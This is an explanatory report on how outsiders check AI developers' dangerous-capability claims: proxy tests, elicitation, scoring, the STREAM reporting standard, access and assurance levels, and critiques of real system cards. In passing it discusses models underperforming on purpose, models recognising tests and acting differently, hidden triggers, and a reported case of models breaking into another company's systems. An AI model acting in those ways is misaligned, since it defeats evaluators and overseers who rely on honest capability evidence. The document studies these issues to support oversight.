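# Outside review of AI developers' dangerous-capability reports: methods, terms and track record

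## Dangerous-capability reports and the outside checks on them

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test those models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. They publish the results in a system card, which covers a model's tests and safeguards, or in a risk report, a longer document in which they argue that the risk from their models is at a stated level. They usually conclude that the risk is acceptable. The developer also built the model, chose the tests and stands to earn money from the release. An outside review is any check of such a claim by people who do not work for the developer. It can range from a critical reading of the published document to weeks of work in the company's offices.

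A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out, or give serious help with, something like a biological attack, a major cyberattack or automated AI research. In biology such tests are nearly always indirect, because it would be irresponsible to test whether a model can help someone make a working pathogen. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute's account of its own testing, covers two substitutes. One is a set of open-ended questions, for example on troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, which software grades against a rubric written by experts. The other is a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a harmless but instructive task with the model's help and others attempt it with existing tools such as internet search. The difference in their results is the "uplift". In cybersecurity, testers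 can test the capability more directly. In a capture-the-flag exercise, they hide a string of text, the flag, in a target computer system and give the model tools for attacking it. The model succeeds if it finds the flag.

Developers' safety policies tie the results to thresholds, levels of capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. For biology, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability triggers security controls and, where outsiders will use the model, safeguards against misuse. For AI research, a model has High capability if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career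 research engineer. The framework defines these thresholds in words and does not detail the tests, so someone at the company has to decide which scores amount to High.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, worked in a similar way. It paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a chapter on risk reports that covers how to select external reviewers and what access to give them.

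### The chain from test to claim

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps: work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and take action if it can. Dividing the procedure into six links makes it easier to see where a safety claim might fail. The first is the choice of test, which determines which tasks stand in for which harm. The second is elicitation, the effort (tools, prompts, repeated attempts, further training) that testers put into getting the model's best performance. The third is the score, which records how the model did. The last three are a comparison of the score with a threshold, a conclusion about risk in the world, and a decision, such as releasing the model.

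The usual argument along this chain is a rule-out, an argument that test results show a model to be below a threshold. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call the general form an inability argument: the system could not do the harmful thing even with every safeguard removed. Its logic is short. Let D stand for "the model can do the dangerous task", P for "the model can do the proxy task", and S for "the model passes the test as the developer ran it". The developer observes not-S and wants to conclude not-D. For that it needs two premises:

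1. If D, then P.
2. If P, then S.

Premise 1, on the choice of test, is false if there is a way to cause the harm that does not require skill at the proxy task. Premise 2, on elicitation and scoring, is false if the testers fail to bring out or record an ability that the model has. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify both premises for human misuse, provided the testers understand attackers well and have better access to the model than attackers do. They see no way at present to justify either premise for a model acting on its own, since it might take a route that no human would think of, or underperform on purpose. A sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), adds that policies for future models also assume evaluators will see warning signs (weaker precursor capabilities) before the dangerous capabilities arrive.

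Failing a proxy test can be evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a model that passes may still be harmless, because the proxy may be easier than the real task. Developers therefore sometimes announce that they "cannot rule out" a capability, rather than that a model has it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) used this wording about Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI based this judgement on expert assessments as well as internal evaluations. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the evidence about Astra as one of two reasons for more urgent work on monitoring and containment during training. A developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous capability has to base its safety argument on its safeguards or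 on the model's reliably good behaviour.

### An invented report

Suppose a developer called Northgate publishes a system card for a model called Heron. The section on cyberattacks reports that Heron solved 11 of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, or 28%, which is below Northgate's rule-out line of 50%. Northgate concludes that Heron cannot give serious help with an attack on critical infrastructure, and has released it with standard safeguards. The arithmetic is right, but any of the six links could still be broken, and a reader could not tell from the card.

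The first issue is the choice of test. The card describes the forty tasks only as "professional-level", so all of them might concern flaws in websites, whereas an attack on a power company would require moving through its internal network. UK AISI has found that performance can vary greatly from one cyber domain to another, so a low score in one is poor evidence about the rest.

The elicitation might have been weak. Northgate allowed one attempt per task and stopped Heron after thirty commands, whereas a real attacker can try again. With ten attempts per task and no command limit, Heron would have solved 24 tasks. Heron might also have recognized that it was being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaved differently than it would in real use.

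Another possibility is that the testers elicited Heron's capabilities well but scored its answers incorrectly. The marking script accepted only exact matches, so it rejected ten correct flags because Heron had put a full stop after each one. Heron's true score is 21 out of 40, which is above the threshold. A reader would need the transcripts to find this error.

A report may compare the model with the wrong people. Northgate based its 50% figure on the performance of security professionals, but its policy threshold concerns help to people with no training, who would solve perhaps two of the forty tasks. A model that solves eleven would help them considerably. Goemans and colleagues therefore tie the comparison to the attacker, saying the results should show that the system does not raise an attacker of one tier to the performance of a higher one.

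Even a correct comparison may not support the conclusion about risk, because the test measured Heron working alone, while the conclusion is about a person working with Heron, who can notice and correct its mistakes. Measuring what they can do together requires something like an uplift study.

Northgate's engineers had been running Heron on internal systems for two months before anyone tested it. After the tests, Northgate trained Heron further and connected it to web search, so the score is for a version that no customer uses.

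In this card the capture-the-flag result is load-bearing evidence, meaning that the developer's conclusion would not follow without it. Real system cards contain many results, and a reviewer has to know which are load-bearing, because a flaw in any of the others would not affect the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers write out the "defeaters" of their own argument, the specific ways the evidence might fail to support the claim. Barnett and Thiergart go further and propose that regulation require developers to publish a list of their assumptions, with a justification for each and review by outside experts.

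### Kinds of outside check

Outsiders can test a claim like Northgate's in five ways. One is a public-information review, which uses only what the developer has published. Reviewers need nobody's permission, and they can ask good questions about Heron, such as where the 50% came from or why a test of a model alone supports a claim about people using it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider such work valuable but insufficient. Published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

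A specialist can also review a test's design without running it, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, calls methodology review. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a biology test that is supposed to measure the ability to make a weapon but may measure general microbiology instead. This kind of review is most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. It cannot catch errors that arise only when someone runs the test. Developers also do not always seek it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one safety policy 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols, partly because the developer had promised to ask for input only as it deemed appropriate.

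Repeating a test can catch mistakes in how it was run. An outsider who reran Northgate's forty tasks would probably notice the full stops. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repetition often reveals implementation errors, biased scoring and surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. But faithfully repeating a badly chosen test will produce the same misleading number. Repeating a test also requires the original prompts and scoring rules, a near-identical version of the model, and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often lack these.

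In a confidential-access review, the developer shares unpublished material under a nondisclosure agreement. The reviewer can question staff and may send an assurance checklist, which lists factual assumptions for the developer to confirm or deny in writing, such as "the model you tested is the model you released". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. This method is weak because the reviewer mostly sees documents and answers that the developer has prepared, and a document may describe how a safeguard should work when it does not work that way in practice.

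An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some risks are hard or impossible to judge in any other way because they depend on how a developer uses and supervises its own models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this with a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The trouble arose long before there was a final version for outsiders to test. But embedded evaluators may see more than they can publish. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report after a pilot there and gave the public a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

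How far along the chain a reviewer gets depends mostly on what the developer hands over:

| Kind of check | Choice of test | Elicitation | Score | Comparison with threshold | Conclusion about risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-information review | If the developer describes the tasks | Rarely | No | If the developer states the line and its basis | Yes, as an argument | Stated reasons only |
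| Comment on method | Yes | Design only | Scoring rules only | Yes | In part | No |
| Repeated tests | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confidential-access review | Yes | From records | From records | Yes | Yes | From records and interviews |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the agreed scope |

The last row assumes generous terms. An embedded evaluator whose agreement covers only the company's monitoring software may learn nothing about its biology tests.

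### Reviewing an argument and assessing a risk

People use "independent review" to mean either checking whether the developer's argument holds up or assessing how dangerous the model is. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first confirmation, where outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning, and the second robustness, where they apply their own methods. Brundage and colleagues make a related distinction between verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or a company. They want auditors to do both.

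The difference matters most when interpreting the result. If a reviewer finds that Northgate's argument fails, Northgate has given no good reason to think Heron is safe, though Heron may still be safe. If the reviewer finds the argument sound, that finding covers only the threats Northgate considered. Someone assessing the risk independently uses their own list of threats, their own tests and their own view of how much risk is too much. They might decide that the serious danger is Heron writing deceptive messages to a power company's employees, which capture-the-flag scores don't measure.

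Where it is feasible, independent testing by an outside assessor is probably better than reviewing the developer's argument, but it is slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside methods vary in quality and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. To rule out a capability, the assessor needs the same two premises as the developer and may be no better able to justify them. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluators to certify that a system is safe. Reviewing an argument is a narrower task, but a reviewer can often finish it in the time available, and it requires the developer to have an argument.

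How much access outside evaluators have is separate from whether they make their own assessment or review the developer's argument. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's past evaluations, including tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that involved neither company. Those were independent assessments made without private access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by contrast, proposes that evaluators with employee-like access should verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, which would use the deepest access to review an argument. A statement that outsiders "reviewed" a model therefore doesn't establish what they could see or whose question they were answering.

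### From the first outside tests to June 2025

The earliest evaluation on METR's list, dated 17 March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude and is listed as a partnership with the developers. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described dangerous-capability evaluation as largely defining an undesirable behaviour and then using bespoke, qualitative techniques to see whether a model would produce it. Anthropic issued its first scaling policy in September, and in November the British government's institute began building what became one of the largest evaluation teams in the world. METR's next listed evaluation, of GPT-4o, dates from August 2024. Eight more had followed by the end of April 2025, six of them in partnership with developers.

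Nearly all of this work tested models, and hardly anyone checked the developers' own reports. One website did, and its creator wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that it was roughly the only analysis of its kind he knew of. In June 2025 the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticized the reports more generally, objecting among other things that nothing held developers accountable for doing their evaluations well or interpreting the results well.

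## What information an outside reviewer needs

Objections to a developer's interpretation of its tests are hard to settle when the report omits the facts that interpretation depends on. The developer could publish many of these facts, but others are too sensitive to publish or mean little until an outsider has confirmed them. A reviewer can get those only by agreement with the developer.

### What the developer has to publish

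*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what public reports should include about benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. These benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns half a point on each for the minimum information or a full point for a more complete account. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

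STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks. Its purpose is to give readers enough information to notice the bad design.

Three criteria concern the link between the test and the harm. The developer should name the capability that the test measures and the threat it bears on, including the type of attacker and the kind of weapon. A reader can then notice that a test has little to do with the threat, or that no test covers one of the threats. The developer should also state which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether it fixed them before running the test. Otherwise, a reader can't tell which results the developer's conclusion depends on, or whether the developer set the threshold after seeing the score. Finally, the developer should give a sample question and answer and say whether they are typical, because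 a test can be easier or less relevant than its name suggests. The developer can black out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen and most of the laboratory protocol in their own example, but a reader still learns the form of the question and that its difficulty is about average for the test.

Nine criteria cover how the test is built and marked. The number of questions shows whether the test is large enough to support a conclusion. If the developer used only some of the questions, how it chose them shows whether the test was made unusually hard, which would make a low score less reassuring. The answer format matters because multiple-choice questions can contain clues, and the scoring rule matters because different rules can give very different scores for the same answers. Knowing who wrote and checked the answer key helps a reader judge how likely it is to contain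 errors. A key can also be too rigid. McCaslin and colleagues mention keys that don't allow answers in alternative units, a fault like the one in the invented Heron report.

The other six criteria apply only to open-ended answers. If people mark the answers, the developer should describe their qualifications and how they were recruited, which can reveal graders who lack the right expertise. It should explain the procedure, including whether graders knew which answers came from a model and how they settled disagreements, since either can bias the score. It should also report how often graders agreed, because low agreement suggests a vague marking scheme or bad questions. If a model marks the answers, the developer should identify it and any changes made to it, as grading models have favoured answers from their own model family. The grading instructions and the number of times the model marked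 each answer show how much of a score could be noise. Comparing the model's marks with those of expert graders can reveal systematic mistakes.

Three criteria help show whether the testers brought out what the model could do. The developer should identify the version it tested and estimate how far it differs from the released one, since early versions are often less capable. It should also list the safeguards that were active and describe any attempts to get round them, so that readers don't mistake a refusal for an inability. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had also damaged the model's performance. Finally, the developer should report the prompts, tools, number of attempts, and limits on time and text used to elicit the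 model's abilities, so that a specialist can judge whether a determined attacker would have got more out of the model.

The developer should report the average score and usually the best score, because an average can hide a rare but dangerous answer. It should also give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If Heron had solved 17 of the 40 tasks (42.5%), and those tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 58%, so the result would not establish that Heron was below the developer's 50% line. STREAM also requires scores under other conditions, such as with more tools or fewer safeguards, or a statement that nobody tested them. This makes it harder for a company to report only the most flattering conditions. In a made-up example in the standard, better supporting software, a larger budget and taking the best of five attempts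 raise a model's score from 47.3% to 63.7%.

Reviewers also need something to compare a score with. If the developer tested people, it should report their number, their qualifications and how it recruited them, because "expert" may mean an expert in the wrong field. It should give the same measures of uncertainty for their scores as for the model's and describe any differences between the two tests, or a reader may compare unlike things. It should also report the time, tools and pay that participants received, which show whether they had a fair chance to do well. A poorly motivated group would score too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that used no human participants should explain why, so that reviewers can tell whether this was a deliberate decision or an oversight, and should offer another comparison. Comparing each model only with earlier models is risky,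 because the comparison models also become more capable and each step can look small.

The last five criteria cover the step from results to a judgement about risk. The developer should state its conclusion and the tests it relied on, so that readers can check whether those tests support the conclusion. It should also describe the results that would have changed its mind and say whether it registered them with anyone in advance, because registering them makes it harder to change the standard later. A forecast of how much the model will improve over the next three to six months, as users find better tools and prompts, helps readers judge whether a model just below a threshold is likely to cross it after release. The report should also give the time between the results and the release, which can reveal a rushed decision, and describe any disagreement with the conclusion, including from the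 company's own experts.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion. This standard is strict, and some omissions matter much more than others. Leaving out the elicitation method, for example, is worse than leaving out a forecast, because readers can check a score without a forecast but need to know how testers elicited the model's capabilities to judge a claim that it lacks a dangerous one.

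### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports that predated it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed available. For most benchmarks, two analysts graded each criterion separately, then all three researchers met to resolve differences. Only one analyst did the initial grading for Gemini. The companies' safety teams were sent the grades for comment before they were final. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

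They gave no overall score for a company. At least one report fully satisfied 8 of their 23 criteria on at least one benchmark. Another 8 were satisfied only partially, and 7 not at all. Each report did worse than this combined record. Anthropic's report fully or partially satisfied at most 11 of 23 criteria on any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report satisfied 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

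Some of the gaps affected what a reader could conclude. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test, which the other two companies did not, but it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. A reader could see that the model had improved but not whether its level was worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

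OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a version of that virology test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures. This version had one correct choice per question. After the o3 report came out, SecureBio, which developed the test, published a recommendation to use a harder format in which the model must find every correct choice. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed another benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

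Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, so a reader couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say which combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

None of the three reports contained a sample question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggested that developers may withhold sample questions and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons. They thought that publishing one partly redacted question would carry little risk of it ending up in training data and spoiling the test, and that an independent body could vouch for the elicitation. They graded reports from spring 2025, had the impression that reporting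 had become more detailed over time, and recommended repeating the comparison for later models.

### What only private access can supply

However complete the report is, its readers have to trust the developer's statements and cannot look for a capability the developer missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy that divides evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. More of each makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, which is called a false negative.

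With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Depending on the terms, they may also see the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or use a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. This extra access helps them tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on how good their prompts are.

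Grey-box access also gives evaluators a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets them train it further on their own data. They may, for example, see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a certain one-word answer, evaluators who sample ten answers have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but they can read the 1% directly from the log-probabilities. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not, so it gives evaluators a better idea of the most the model could do.

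White-box access lets evaluators see and change a model's internal activity and train the model towards any objective they choose. They can look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, or alter its internal activity to bring out a hidden ability. The evidence that this works comes from models with public weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so its value for such models was still a reasonable extrapolation.

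Information about the model helps evaluators decide where to look. Knowing which dual-use topics were in the training data helps them predict what the model may have learned. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain why the model failed to answer a dangerous question. Details of the safeguards help evaluators find weak points to attack. The developer's own test results help them spot gaps and interpret their findings. Developers share anything from yes-or-no answers about these results to full reports and transcripts. An example of a yes-or-no answer is OpenAI's attestation to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

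Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build supporting software or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons, so they tend to find only the obvious dangers. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one the evaluators tested.

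Extra access of one kind can partly make up for a lack of another. For example, log-probabilities save time because evaluators need fewer repeated attempts. But a thousand pages of documents are little use to a team with five days, and a hidden trigger in the model may be very hard to find with black-box access even if evaluators have the entire training dataset.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. AL1 is black-box access with mostly minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. In their interpretation, these levels correspond to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". AL1 includes at least 20 business days, so the evaluations of the two Claude models were too short to meet even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues think AL2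 is already feasible for developers.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas access levels describe what evaluators receive. They consider the whole company as well as individual models. The AALs differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without verification.

At AAL-1, a small team tests one system for a few weeks or months, reads a limited amount of internal material and accepts most of the company's statements. The team can find obvious safeguard failures and dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, but it will miss abilities that only sophisticated methods would reveal. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

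In an AAL-2 audit, which takes months, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's tests, read decision records, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they tested is the one in use. This lets them detect cherry-picked results and differences between written policy and practice. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss an undisclosed training run.

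AAL-3 auditors would stay for years, with white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything. They would also account for the company's use of computing power, so that a large secret training run would appear as a discrepancy. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring systems. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that a well-funded adversary was trying to cheat. They would verify the hardware itself, make unannounced inspections and use several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

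Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible at the time. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

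The labels in these two schemes differ slightly. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind log-probabilities, in the black-box access for AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box. A reviewer should therefore list exactly what the developer provided, since "black-box access" may or may not include logits.

### What each side wants to keep secret

Developers have reasons to refuse some of this access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that evaluators also have information they want to keep private. They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to withhold.

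A developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Competitors could copy details of its design and training, and attackers could use details of its safeguards. Even log-probabilities can reveal information about a model's size and structure. Training data may contain legally protected personal information. A developer may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy, such as hiding its data to avoid copyright claims, or being vague about versions so that it can submit a safer-looking one for testing than the one it sells.

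Evaluators mainly want to protect their test questions. If the questions enter training data, a later model may score well because it has seen the answers. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Evaluators also have reason to hide their methods, since a developer that knows exactly what they will measure can raise its score without making the model safer. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce emissions only during them.

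It is hard to protect both sets of secrets because developers want to check that evaluators keep to the agreed limits, and the simplest way is to watch them. Outside evaluators usually reach a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some companies offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this applied to outside evaluations or whether an evaluator could verify it. Because of this risk, the creators of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

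Developers can give auditors less help when the auditors keep their methods secret. After reading the final report of an early audit by ARC, the organisation now called METR, Anthropic staff concluded that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give most of this help by providing more access and information. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would remain more independent.

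Contracts can protect much of what developers want to keep confidential. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential documents in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. An AI developer can likewise use nondisclosure agreements with liability for breaches, lend auditors monitored laptops, or divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. The contract usually also has to settle who may redact the findings. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

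Technical measures can let evaluators study a model without taking a copy. A developer can offer selected grey-box or white-box tools through its own servers, so that the weights never leave them. It can also give each version of the model an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators can confirm which version they tested without learning anything about its design. These measures do little to protect the evaluator's secrets. Secure enclaves could protect both sides by isolating a computation inside a chip, so that neither party sees the other's data. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Cryptographic proofs could in principle establish facts about a model without revealing it, but the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assumed that the developer could see the whole audit.

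A neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets and pass on only what each needed. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators have little power to insist on such an arrangement while evaluations are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

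### The least information for each claim

A reviewer can check some claims using only a good public report, but others require access that no developer had given by January 2026. In the table, "checkable" means that a competent reviewer would have a reasonable chance of noticing if the claim were false.

| Safety claim | Least information that makes it checkable | How a reviewer can get it |
|---|---|---|
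| The test is a good stand-in for the harm | The threat, a typical question with its answer, and the answer format | Public report, with dangerous details removed |
| The model is less capable than human experts | Who the experts were, their scores with uncertainty, and the conditions for people and model | Public report |
| The score is below the rule-out line | The line, its basis and when the company set it; number of questions and runs; transcripts and marking rules | Public report for the reasoning; private records for the score |
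| The score is close to the best the model can do | Full elicitation details, a version that does not refuse, and time to try better methods | Black-box access, preferably for 20 business days or more; grey-box access for a firmer answer |
| The model is not hiding an ability | The ability to train the model further and probably to inspect its internal activity | Grey-box or white-box access; methods still unproven on closed models |
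| The tested model is the released model | Version identifiers and a comparison of the two models' behaviour | AAL-2; a signed assurance checklist gives only the company's word |
| The safeguards prevent misuse | The model with safeguards on and off, and the filters' responses to attempted attacks | Grey-box access |
| The company followed its own release policy | Decision records and interviews with the staff involved | AAL-2 |
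| The company has no undisclosed model that is more dangerous | An account of all major uses of computing power | AAL-3 |
| The claim holds even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Verified hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | AAL-4, not yet feasible in January 2026 |

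## Reviewing a published report without private access

Most people who want to check a developer's safety claim have only the published report. To judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion, a reviewer should first find the claim and the evidence it depends on, then ask what result would have changed the developer's mind. The reviewer should then look for signs of weak elicitation and compare the report with other people's scores on the same tests and with the developer's earlier statements.

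Zach Stein-Perlman applied all of these steps to reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). He was also building AI Safety Claims Analysis, a website on the developers' evaluations. The models he discussed are now old, but his examples show how each step works.

### The claim and the evidence for it

The reviewer should write the claim down in one sentence that names the model, the harm and the threshold, because one report can contain different claims about different models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds of concern and didn't need strong safeguards. Only the statement about Sonnet 4 is a rule-out. The wording also matters. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely"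 enable progress through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. A model that often helped with most of those stages would fit this description, so the statement is much weaker than a claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

A reviewer can find which evidence a conclusion depends on by leaving out each result in turn and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. It described the first as nearly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. None of these results supports the claim that o3 was below the threshold. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but, as Stein-Perlman objected, didn't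 explain how it knew they couldn't already give such help.

Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests and mentioned open-ended probing of the model, but didn't publish the results of the probing. Its statement about bottleneck stages seems to rest on those results. Anthropic published many results for Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't say which ones its conclusions depended on. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is below a threshold, because both models could be above it.

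If the developer has published enough numbers, the reviewer should also check the statistics. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan disputed OpenAI's interpretation of an experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI had divided the task into five stages. Access to GPT-4 improved the experts' performance at all five and the students' performance at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, applied a correction that made the standard for statistical significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Such a correction makes sense when a positive result on any one of several tests would count as a finding. But OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 helped with the whole task, and Chan found that the combined improvement was significant.

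### What would have changed the developer's mind

OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Deep Research, one of its systems, had solved 70% of those challenges without using the internet. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient, so a reader can't tell whether 70% was close to the threshold or far below it. Google DeepMind didn't publish its cyber thresholds either, but that omission matters less because its models scored low. Stein-Perlman accepted that the scores were low enough to suggest that the models weren't dangerous.

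If the developer states a threshold, the reviewer can check whether a dangerous model would cross it. Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's thresholds for its Claude 4 models absurd, one for an uplift experiment and one for a set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has thresholds for the same two kinds of test.

In the uplift experiment, participants wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants scored 24% on average without a model and 50% with one, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. The uplift, which is the ratio of the two scores, was about 2.1 in both groups. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and thought that 5 or more would bring significant additional risk. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible uplift for the outside participants was 100/24, or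 about 4.2. No model could have reached an uplift of 5 in this experiment, however dangerous it was. An uplift of 2.8 was possible and would have required the outside participants to average about 67% with the model.

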